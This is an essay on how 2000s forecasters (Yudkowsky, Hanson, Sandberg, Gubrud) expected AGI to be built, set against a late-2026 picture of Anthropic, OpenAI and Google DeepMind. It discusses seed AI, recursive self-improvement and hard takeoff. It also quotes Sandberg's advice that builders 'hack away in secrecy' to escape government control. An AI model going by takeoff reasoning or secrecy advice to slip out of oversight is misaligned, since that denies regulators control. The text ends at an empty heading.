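# Who would build advanced AI: the forecasts of the 2000s and what happened

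## The forecasters of the 2000s and the three builders they imagined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most kinds of thinking that people can do. In the 2000s hardly anyone worked on building it. The few who took it seriously argued over whether it would first be built by a handful of programmers with a program that could improve itself, a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or an ordinary commercial industry of many competing firms. They argued mostly in public and in writing, and their mailing list archives still exist, so anyone can look up what they expected and why.

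### Where the argument took place

Most AI researchers in the 2000s built programs that each did one job, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) called this work "narrow AI" in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection of papers they edited, which gave the field its name. They wrote that research on general intelligence had kept "a very low profile". Scientists who thought general intelligence was possible disagreed about when it would be achieved, and the serious estimates the editors had heard ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

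Peter Voss, who ran his own AGI project and wrote a chapter for the book, tried to explain why so few others were working on AGI. He wrote that 80% of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of separate skills. Of the rest, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or very far off. Of those still left, 80% work on specialised projects because the results come sooner, and 80% of the remainder have "a poor conceptual framework". That leaves 16 researchers in every 10,000. Voss admitted that this was a caricature, and the last step is plainly a criticism of his rivals. But his survey of similar projects is also short, and several of them were already dormant or abandoned. The active ones included Cyc, a long effort to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts into a database, and Novamente, which Ben Goertzel directed. Goertzel (2007) complained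 elsewhere of "distressingly little research" on AGI, though he had noticed a few workshops on "human level intelligence" at mainstream AI conferences.

Novamente had grown out of Webmind, one of the few companies in the field. An October 2000 message to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, describes long email discussions among Webmind's staff about the morality of the minds they hoped to build, mixed in with bug reports and beginners' questions about programming in Java.

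The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the one nonprofit alongside the companies. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky, then 20, was its main thinker.

Much of the discussion took place on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. The Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists, had started the Extropians list in the 1990s. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, its older archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. AI was one subject among many, along with Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology and politics. The members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer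 Marvin Minsky. SL4 had a narrower focus. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level of Yudkowsky's ranking of ideas about the future by how much they shocked people. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from Extropians and that AGI was its main topic, especially whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. The list had moderators, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

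The forecasters also held meetings, most of them small. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, held one in spring 2000. Its programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering*, listed an introduction to the "Singularity" (the idea that machine intelligence would make progress too fast to predict) and a session on wireless regulation in Tonga. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, and that November Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, which hosted much of the later argument.

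The same people kept appearing in all these places. Goertzel, whose own designs competed with SIAI's, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler each wrote a line of praise for the front of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The forecasters had read one another's posts for years, so where they agreed, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

### AGI, seed AI and takeoff

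The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He applied the phrase to systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain. The term did not spread from his paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin wanted a better title for a book they had provisionally called "Real AI". He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the phrase. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

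The difference between the two definitions still causes trouble. Gubrud defined the machine by the work it could take over. Goertzel and Pennachin also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts how later definitions have mostly moved towards performance. OpenAI's, for instance, describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

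A seed AI is a program that starts out less able than a person and rewrites itself into something more capable. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, credits him with the term and describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human help. Voss used the term more loosely, for a system that uses basic abilities to acquire higher ones and that people teach more than they program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the dream of self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science.

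Recursive self-improvement is the loop that is supposed to carry a seed AI upwards: the AI improves itself, and each improvement helps produce the next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explained it with a bond. Suppose an investor collects the interest every year and puts it in a drawer. The pile *y* then grows in a straight line with time *t*:

y = mt

where *m* is the rate. If the investor spends the interest on more bonds, the growth at each moment depends on how much is already there:

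dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) for a starting value of 1.

The straight line roughly describes a program improved by human engineers, who act as a constant force from outside, while the curve describes a program that improves itself. Yudkowsky expected a real AI to develop less smoothly than this equation implies, with bottlenecks and sudden insights, and thought that the process would either peter out or run away. He argued that it would advance at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

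Readers criticized this in the comments below the post. One pointed out that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast growth from slow. That is mathematically correct. With *m* at 0.02 per hour the quantity doubles in about 35 hours, and with *m* at 0.02 per year it doubles in about 35 years, on the same curve. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint by saying that human timescales are a small part of a huge range of possible speeds, and that a process with no special reason to run at human speed probably won't. His critic answered that AI would start out at human speed because people would do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for its parts.

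A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human to far greater ability within hours or weeks. The forecasters also called it "FOOM", a word meant to sound like something going up. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as the same climb over years or decades. *Creating Friendly AI* had already given reasons besides the self-improvement loop to expect a fast takeoff, including that an AI can add hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

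The speed of takeoff directly affects who would build advanced AI. If takeoff lasts a week, a one-week lead may decide the outcome, and the size of rival organisations hardly matters. If it lasts twenty years, rivals have time to catch up by copying, hiring and buying.

### The three builders

**The small team.** If a program can develop most of its intelligence itself, people need to write only the beginning, and a few very good programmers might manage that. SIAI was founded on this idea. Its stated mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This was a plan rather than a forecast, but it implies that SIAI thought the plan could work. Voss reasoned similarly about his own project. He argued that if programmers concentrate on the essentials of intelligence and leave the rest for the system to learn, the problem becomes in some respects simpler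 than many goals of mainstream AI.

**The state or the military.** Gubrud's paper warns about arms races. Most of it concerns molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble products atom by atom and can copy themselves. He expected that once such machines seemed about five years away, governments and militaries would stimulate and coordinate national efforts, with industry heavily involved, because no country could risk letting a rival get there first. He then argued that advanced AI would create essentially the same dilemmas even if nanotechnology never worked, since a fully automated war machine would not depend on people, who can be tired or reluctant. Others on the lists assumed that governments would be interested and looked for ways to get around them. In an August 1999 message, *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, one Extropian imagined an open-source "AI@home" running on a few million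 volunteers' computers and game consoles, and doubted that any government could build a bigger machine.

Hanson was the best-known defender of the view that a broad industry would build advanced AI, much as it had built other technologies. Many organisations would each contribute a part, buy and borrow from one another, and advance together, without any single project getting far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson had no such project to promote, and he based his forecast on how economies had grown before. He argued for it against Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

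### Sandberg's eight cases

Five years before that debate, the Swedish Extropian Anders Sandberg had set out what the choice between these builders depends on. He posted his analysis on 12 August 2003, from an address at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, in a thread that had begun with a "Perl AI Weblog". The weblog was probably by A. T. Murray, a hobbyist who was advertising a homemade "Seed AI" on programmers' lists at the time. In a message to the Python list, *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, Murray announced that AI "has been solved in theory". Few readers can have believed him, but the thread's subject line raised the question of whether this sort of thing was safe or prudent, which is fair to ask about amateurs in general.

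Sandberg (2003), in *Re: Is this safe/prudent?*, answered with three questions that have two possible answers each, making eight cases. The first is whether an AI can develop itself rapidly, which he called "autodevelopment". The second is whether it must first pass a high threshold of complexity or whether finding the right seed is enough. The third is whether the effect on the world is large or small. Sandberg thought that self-improvement might level off early and leave even the best AIs "far from omnipotent".

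| Case | Rapid self-development? | High threshold? | Effect | Builder it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Small | Nobody in particular: AI advances step by step and never becomes very smart |
| 2 | No | No | Large | A broad research base, which can push on to superintelligence |
| 3 | No | Yes | Small | Only a huge push would get anywhere, and few would pay for it |
| 4 | No | Yes | Large | A huge push, presumably by a state or something as rich |
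| 5 | Yes | No | Small | Small groups have a chance, though big projects have an edge |
| 6 | Yes | No | Large | The same as case 5, with far more at stake |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Small | A "Manhattan" project: amateurs are unlikely to get there |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Large | The same as case 7, with far more at stake |

"Manhattans" was Sandberg's word for giant centralised efforts, after the American wartime project to build the atomic bomb. He named the builders in the last four rows. In the first four, he described what progress would require but mostly left the builder open because he wanted to get on to the takeoff cases. He added that he regarded refined versions of the slow cases as real possibilities. In those slow cases, he imagined that general intelligence turns out to be "messy and incompressible", so that no short program can capture it. His "broad research base" could equally mean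 universities or companies. Still, it is the only branch of the tree where success needs the work of many separate groups, so Hanson's industry fits best there.

Sandberg took Yudkowsky to believe that seed AI was possible, had "a not too high threshold" and would be powerful, which is case 6 in the table. Someone who accepts all of that except the low threshold is in case 8 and should expect a Manhattan project to win. So two people can agree about what the finished machine will do and still expect different builders, because they disagree about how hard it is to get started. The disagreement with Hanson is over an earlier question, whether rapid self-development happens at all. Sandberg estimated that most academic AI researchers also thought it would not, and so were not very worried.

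In the last four rows, the builder is the same whatever the size of the effect. Sandberg noticed partway through that he had been treating the size of the effect as the AI's real power, and corrected himself because policy depends on *perceived* power. Governments will leave AI alone if they think it is harmless, even if it is about to transform the world, and will try to control it if they think it could dominate the world, even if its effect later turns out to be modest.

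A worried government's response would depend on how high it believes the threshold is. If it believes the threshold is high, it fears only other Manhattan projects and can ignore hobbyists. Sandberg compared this with the position of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that wanted one international project to develop nanotechnology first and then give nearly everyone restricted versions of it, so that nobody would need a competing programme. He disagreed with that proposal a good deal, but saw that believers in case 8 could make the same argument for AI. He also suspected that a body set up to monopolise one technology would soon try to monopolise the next.

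If the government believes the threshold is low, a central project may be too slow, because any of "a myriad amateurs, companies and states" might launch something while it is being set up. Sandberg thought that in the political climate two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials who came to share Yudkowsky's beliefs would treat private AI research like homemade bioweapons. "Expect marines kicking in doors," he wrote. In 2003, policymakers either had not heard of seed AI or did not believe in it, so there were no Manhattan projects or raids, and others were free to try building it.

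Sandberg did not predict who would win, attach probabilities to his cases, or say which case he thought described the real world. His tree also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of "high threshold", which might mean that the idea is hard to find or that the machine is expensive to build. A brilliant small group could find the idea and still be unable to afford the machine. He considered how perceived power would affect governments and the public, but not what investors would do if they came to believe in that power.

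He ended with advice for what he called the "AI underground", the people who believed in seeds. Those who thought the threshold was low should spread their views only if they wanted the raids. If they trusted themselves to build AI correctly, they should "hack away in secrecy". If they were sure that AI would be safe, or would only change the world a little, they might as well give away their source code. Those who thought the threshold was high needed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he suggested the Singularity Institute, a popular open-source effort or "selling out to North Korea". They should go public if they expected a place in the big project or a fair chance in a race between several, and keep quiet if they distrusted the big project.

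On this reasoning, most people who thought a seed AI would be easy to build would say nothing, and Sandberg concluded that others were probably working in cellars, unknown to the list. SIAI, however, published its designs and intentions. If Sandberg was even partly right about the others, the archives are a biased sample of what believers in the small team thought, because those who took the idea most seriously had the most reason not to post.

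## Who leads in late 2026, and how a forecast is scored against it

Sandberg suspected in 2003 that people were building AI in cellars without the rest of the list knowing. If they were, none of them has taken the lead. In late 2026 three companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI unit). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies are behind them.

### The ranking

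Developers choose which of their own test results to publish, so the better evidence comes from outsiders who give every model the same tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, does this and combines its results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index from nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. One of the coding tests has 132 tasks from real software projects, and graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Tests with secret questions or answers make up 60% of the score, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

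Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on its release in mid-November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored 5 points more than its predecessor, which implies a score of 62. A day later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third, with a score of 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

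The same three companies led in January, in a different order, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Google then fell back and later recovered. In Artificial Analysis's September standings, Google had no model in the top six, and Meta was the third company, with a score of 48.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
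|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| September | 4.3 | 53 | 53 | Outside the top six models |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 18 November | 5 | 65 | 62 | 61 |

The firm changed the tests from version to version, so only the last two rows can be compared. Google gained 11 points between them in about three weeks.

The order also depends on who does the testing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive and thought Gemini 4 Neon overrated. This hardly matters for most of the old forecasts, which were about kinds of organisation, not which of several similar companies would be ahead in a given month.

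The number of serious contenders is harder to determine. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within three points of Anthropic's best model at about a third of the cost per task. In October the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader, though the gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which tests the index includes. Moonshot and Meta each still had the best model on one of the index's nine tests. A fair count is three leaders and at least three others, Meta, xAI and Moonshot, that can get near them on some tests or undercut them on price.

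An index like this covers only models that testers can access, so it would miss a secret government system. There is some indirect evidence that no such system exists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind the most important models. A secret project of similar size would probably need a very large order from the same foundry, which would be hard to hide.

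### What it costs to lead

Anthropic is the easiest of the three to study, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which uses the amended filing, puts the total through September at $18.8 billion, more than four times the figure for the same months of 2025. This spending covers answering customers' requests as well as developing new models. It averaged about $107 million a day in the third quarter, and at that rate the $124 million Anthropic raised in its Series A round in May 2021 would last about 28 hours.

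Anthropic has also committed to pay far more in the future, about $895 billion in purchases and leases according to Sacra. Half of this is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. About $70 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, when Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its contracts with Amazon cover up to 5 gigawatts of data-centre power, and those with Google and the chip company Broadcom cover about 3.5 gigawatts, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The contracts run into the 2030s, so these figures describe planned capacity.

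Much of the money so far has come from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Sacra puts the total raised at about $125 billion. A company in this position needs investors mainly because it must commit to data centres years before it knows whether anyone will pay to use them.

OpenAI's accounts look much worse. In 2025 it had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained these figures, which OpenAI had not filed, and the *Financial Times* verified them. In March 2026 the company raised another $122 billion, iAfrica reported. Whichever company leads therefore needs access to hundreds of billions of dollars, whether or not it makes money.

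These amounts will soon be out of date. Stanford HAI found that the computing power behind models notable for their influence, size or results has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that would multiply it by about 36 in three years.

Small groups still do important work inside the large companies. According to Sacra, The Information reported in November 2026 that 15 people at Anthropic were working on a custom chip and using the company's own model for the engineering. That team belongs to an organisation with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, whereas a 2000s forecast about a small team meant one that could manage without such a parent.

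### Ownership, secrecy and motive

Industry now makes over 90% of notable models, by Stanford HAI's count. That count covers far more models than the handful at the top of the rankings, all of which were made by companies.

Google is a large, established company that can build its models into its search engine, office software and phones. Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger and have their own management and shareholders, but they depend on larger companies for hardware. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and has a contract worth at least $121 billion to host its computing. Forecasts that a new company would win and forecasts that an old one would win are therefore both only partly right.

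OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell the use of their best models and keep the weights (the trained parameters) to themselves. For several of their largest systems, they also no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, parameter count or training time, according to the United Nations University. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, while outside estimates of training compute have kept rising. The most likely explanation is that the developers of the biggest models have stopped reporting their parameter counts. Chinese companies give away the weights of many models, but these models score well below the leaders.

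Motive is the hardest thing to establish, because the best evidence is what companies write about themselves. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case to develop "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, while the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought Anthropic had played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, to look as much like a normal business as possible.

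He took the core of the business plan to be "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So an idea that a few hundred people discussed on SL4 and the Extropians list is now part of a share offering. But lawyers write a prospectus with investors and lawsuits in mind, so it is weak evidence of what the founders privately want. We can say with some confidence that commercial and idealistic motives both affect how the company is set up, and that commercial activity funds it.

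### The grades

Each forecast gets a separate grade on each of five points, because it can be right on some and wrong on others. For example, a forecaster can be right that companies would build advanced AI but badly wrong about how much money they would need.

| Point | Outcome in late 2026 | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Commercial companies, both young and established | Companies lead | Companies do much of the work under someone else's direction, or only one kind of company can succeed | A state, a university, a charity or volunteers lead |
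| Serious contenders | Three in front and at least three more within reach | A handful | Two, or several dozen | One project without a near rival, or hundreds on a level |
| Resources needed | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Only very rich organisations can afford it | Expensive, but within reach of an ordinary company or university | A few people with ordinary computers can do it |
| Openness | Leaders sell access and keep weights and methods secret | The public can use the AI but cannot see how it works | Leaders hide the AI altogether | Leaders publish their designs |
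| Motive | Profit, together with stated concern for humanity | Both | One of the two | Mainly something else, such as military advantage |

The fourth grade, "unresolved", applies when a claim concerns a stage that AI has not reached, when it depends on a condition that was never met, or when careful readers still disagree about what it meant. A forecaster who said nothing about a point gets no grade on it.

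The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a forecast of twelve serious contenders was not much further from the truth than a forecast of eight. Being right on one point also means little by itself, since a random choice among the three types of builder had a one in three chance of being correct. Luck is less likely to explain a good score across all five points, though they are not independent, because someone who expects enormous costs will naturally expect a few rich organisations.

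### Plans, warnings and vague claims

Much of what people wrote in the 2000s was never meant as a forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not projecting the future. A plan like this is graded on the beliefs behind it, not on whether events followed it. If its author proposes to build AI with a few programmers, he must think that a few programmers could be enough, and that belief is graded under resources.

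Warnings pose a different problem because people may act on them. If governments heed a warning about an arms race and avoid one, the warning has succeeded and should not be counted as a mistake. Many warnings are also conditional. Gubrud, for example, warned of national efforts that would begin when molecular nanotechnology seemed close. It has never seemed close, so that part of his paper remains unresolved. His separate argument about AI should be graded on its own.

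One message can mix forecasts with other kinds of statement. The Extropian who imagined an "AI@home" on volunteers' computers was making a proposal. He also doubted that any government could build a bigger machine, which counts as a forecast because it is a claim about the world that could turn out false.

Choosing which predictions to grade can bias the result as much as the grading. The Extropians archive is so large that somebody in it has probably predicted almost anything, so a search for people who were right will find some. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of which of the two had predicted better, tried to avoid this bias by scoring only one long document, the published debate with its follow-ups. It mostly kept claims that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once, and left out those for which strong evidence had not since emerged. The same caution suits the mailing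 lists, where a view that somebody defended over months is better evidence of their reasoning than a remark they made once.

Even a clear claim can be hard to score. Hanson had thought Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, a promising approach, and Yudkowsky had thought it nearly hopeless. A determined defender could still say that Cyc has customers and may yet succeed. The reviewer therefore asked which view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. Someone who trusted Hanson about Cyc would have been far more surprised, so the reviewer gave the point to Yudkowsky. The same test is useful for claims that a small team could build AGI, because a defender can always say that a lone genius could have built it in 2005 and merely didn't.

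A forecast can't be scored if nobody can tell what the forecaster expected. Yudkowsky later recalled having argued to Hanson that people can design cars without a special "Car Design Cortex", and he took models such as GPT-3, which have a fairly simple design and many abilities, as support for his side. The reviewer searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The debate does contain Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights separated the AI of the time from human level, but neither man was clear enough to settle who was right. Yudkowsky looks right if the claim means that a simple design will be able to do many things. The reviewer thought Hanson's expectation of many small improvements fitted better if it means that progress will come in a few big leaps.

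A commenter on the review distinguished forecasters, who work out what will happen and write it down, from astrologers, who write things that later readers will take for correct predictions. If people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, the commenter suggested, it may have been astrology. That is a little harsh on Yudkowsky and Hanson, who were arguing about the nature of intelligence and had no idea that anyone would score them fifteen years later, but it is a good reason to withhold credit for a claim that would have fitted almost any outcome. The method also leaves room for judgment, and another commenter, who liked the review, thought that it misread the evidence in several places.

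### Why the answer is provisional

Most of the forecasts concern AI at or above human level, and whether current models qualify depends on the definition. Gubrud's definition, for example, covers nearly any industrial operation. In Artificial Analysis's robotics test, the best models can now do most of the basic tasks, and the firm is adding harder ones. That is impressive for language models, but it falls far short of Gubrud's definition.

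So the developers who lead in 2026 may not be the ones who eventually build advanced AI. Google's year shows that one month's ranking is weak evidence of who will lead later, although the recovery of a company with Google's money is much less surprising than the arrival of an unknown would be. A believer in seed AI can also reply that the decisive step is still to come. On that view, everything the companies have built so far came before takeoff, and a small group with the right idea could still overtake them.

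Nothing that has happened so far can refute the claim about the last step, so it stays unresolved. The claims about how the world would get this far can be graded now. Twenty years of events have gone against the forecast that a few programmers with ordinary computers would reach the front of the field before any large company did. The two kinds of claim could still get opposite grades. If one of Anthropic's models improved itself within days, in a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars, the people who predicted a hard takeoff would have been right about its speed, but those among them who expected it to start in a basement would still have been wrong about who could afford it.

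## The small team with a self-improving program

The case for the small team, in which a seed AI does most of the work, has four steps:

1. A few people find the right design for a program that can understand and change its own workings.
2. The program improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.
3. The improvements stay inside the project.
4. The program passes everyone else's before they can copy it, buy it or shut it down.

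A small team wins only if all four conditions are true. If the design is right but each improvement takes thousands of expensive experiments, the team has to become a large company or sell itself to one. If the improvements leak, its rivals improve too. If the program needs ten years to overtake those rivals, they will notice before it does.

### From tic-tac-toe to takeoff

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the SL4 list an unusually concrete account of how the work would go. (GISAI, short for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", was the document describing his design.) At first the program would work toward general intelligence while modifying itself more or less blindly. Then it would use that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. Finally it would bring its skills up to human level, or take on more hardware, until it surpassed humans.

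Yudkowsky's early milestones were modest. The programmers would get each part to work alone, then get all the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought together. They would pick the thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it produced that thought, without writing any code specially for it. Later the program would have to form the concept "three billiard balls", then "three", then "number", which he expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that at some point along the way the programmers could teach it tic-tac-toe.

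Self-improvement had to take the program most of the way from tic-tac-toe to a mind greater than any human's. Yudkowsky thought that once the program wrote its own machine code, the remaining work would look "more like teaching and less like programming", and the last stage would probably go faster than the others. The team would not have to grow if the program took over the labour.

In this message, Yudkowsky said a hard takeoff has begun when an AI's self-improvement needs no significant further human input and will not stop until the AI has far surpassed human intelligence. This definition doesn't specify a duration, and it is a more useful test for 2026 than "hours or weeks" because anyone can ask how much human input the best systems still need. Yudkowsky could not say when the takeoff would start. He believed he knew how to build enough for one, but not how much of that was necessary,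 and he worried more that it would come early than that it would never come.

Hanson's main doubt was how long the improvement would last. *Fund UberTool?*, one of his essays in the 2008 debate, pointed out that ordinary tools already improve each other in loops. For example, A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. When the loop is short and the help is strong, the tools can improve very quickly for a while. But these "storms" usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a business plan from UberTool Corp. If Hanson was right, most loops end too soon to put one team ahead of everybody else, so showing that a program can help to improve itself is only a small part of the argument.

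### Yudkowsky's change of plan

Yudkowsky had at first proposed nearly the opposite of a small team. Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010. He wrote that a true mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. In his view, a project working alone would spend all its money on writing and debugging a few simple algorithms and the crudest features of its own tools.

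So he wanted to spread the work across an industry. A nonprofit institute would design a core AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare, and release both as open source, like Linux. Businesses would build on them for their own reasons. He advised against trying to replace human experts, which he called the "sparkly minefield" of AI. He wanted the first product to be an intelligent debugger, followed later by a programming language with some common sense of its own. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a large cut in software costs would be enough to make companies adopt the AI and pay for better versions. With an industry doing most of the development, the institute could concentrate on the seed AI and finally rent a supercomputer to run it.

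The date of 2010 was a deadline. He thought that, without intervention, the world would get molecular nanotechnology around 2010 or earlier and AI around 2020, and he expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years sooner than he forecast, and he did not believe a private effort could move that fast.

His budget had several stages:

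| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About $100,000, with $300,000 available to last three years | One developer on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects with at least two full-time developers |
| Middle | About $10 million | Full-time development teams, writers and somebody to recruit volunteers and companies |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Enough to reach the Singularity, perhaps before nanotechnology |

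Yudkowsky called these figures "guesstimates", even as to the order of magnitude. He expected the institute to begin with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor. He thought they could probably finish the work, given unlimited time. This seems consistent with his claim that no single project could do it only if one counts the volunteers. He rejected venture capital partly because an investor would insist on owning the code, which would leave him with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

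Even this plan depended heavily on one person. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that by 2000 it needed only 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler, and he aspired to be the Drexler. He thought the ideas he already had would be enough, though he expected to laugh at them in five years.

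After SIAI's founding in July 2000, he added a note at the top of the plan warning that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, that SIAI did not intend to work by open source, and that the whole technological timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team". His stated reason was that a better understanding of seed AI "may make it possible" to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He pointed readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, his revised design, and kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

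In about seven months, he went from thinking that no realistically funded project could build a mind to planning to build one with a private team. The only reason he gave was a better theory; he cited no experiment or working program. When people have just understood part of a problem, the rest often looks smaller to them, and I know of no forecast from this period that this feeling influenced more.

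The plan Yudkowsky discarded has held up better than the one that replaced it. Commercial demand paid for most of the progress, and programming became one of the main uses of AI. Yudkowsky called source code the "ancestral savannah" of computer intelligence, and in 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly described gains in coding as a path to "AI takeoff". By the grades set out earlier, the plan's budget of up to $1 billion or more was partly right on resources. The plan was wrong about openness and about putting a charity at the centre. Its replacement, a private research team, was wrong about resources as well.

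### The guess of 2005 to 2020

People often quote SIAI as having expected AI to reach its critical stage between 2005 and 2020. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the range to SIAI's web page *Introduction to the Singularity*, archived on 17 October 2000, and quotes the passage. SIAI guessed there that "our final-stage AI" would reach "transhumanity" between those years, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and "heavily contingent on funding levels".

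In this passage, SIAI was predicting when its own program would succeed, which is a narrower claim than the usual quotation suggests. Its best guess fell in the first half of the range. Yudkowsky had been more cautious in a 1999 message to the Extropians list, which the same post quotes. He gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend human intelligence, and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project, then called Elisson. By October 2000, the institute's best guess was much closer to 2006 than to 2020. This change fits the note on the plan, since a seed AI that takes fewer resources can also come sooner.

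SIAI never produced such an AI, in 2010 or in 2020. The guess did depend on funding that never came, but a shortage of money is a poor excuse for the revised forecast, because SIAI had just decided that it needed less money than before.

SIAI was also wrong about the method. On the same page it denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power", and proposed to work out the functions of the mind one subsystem at a time until it had a complete blueprint. The companies that lead in 2026 instead trained large networks on enormous amounts of data, without such a blueprint, and most of the abilities came from the training. They also needed many technical ideas, so they did more than "simply" add data and computing power.

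### Webmind and Novamente

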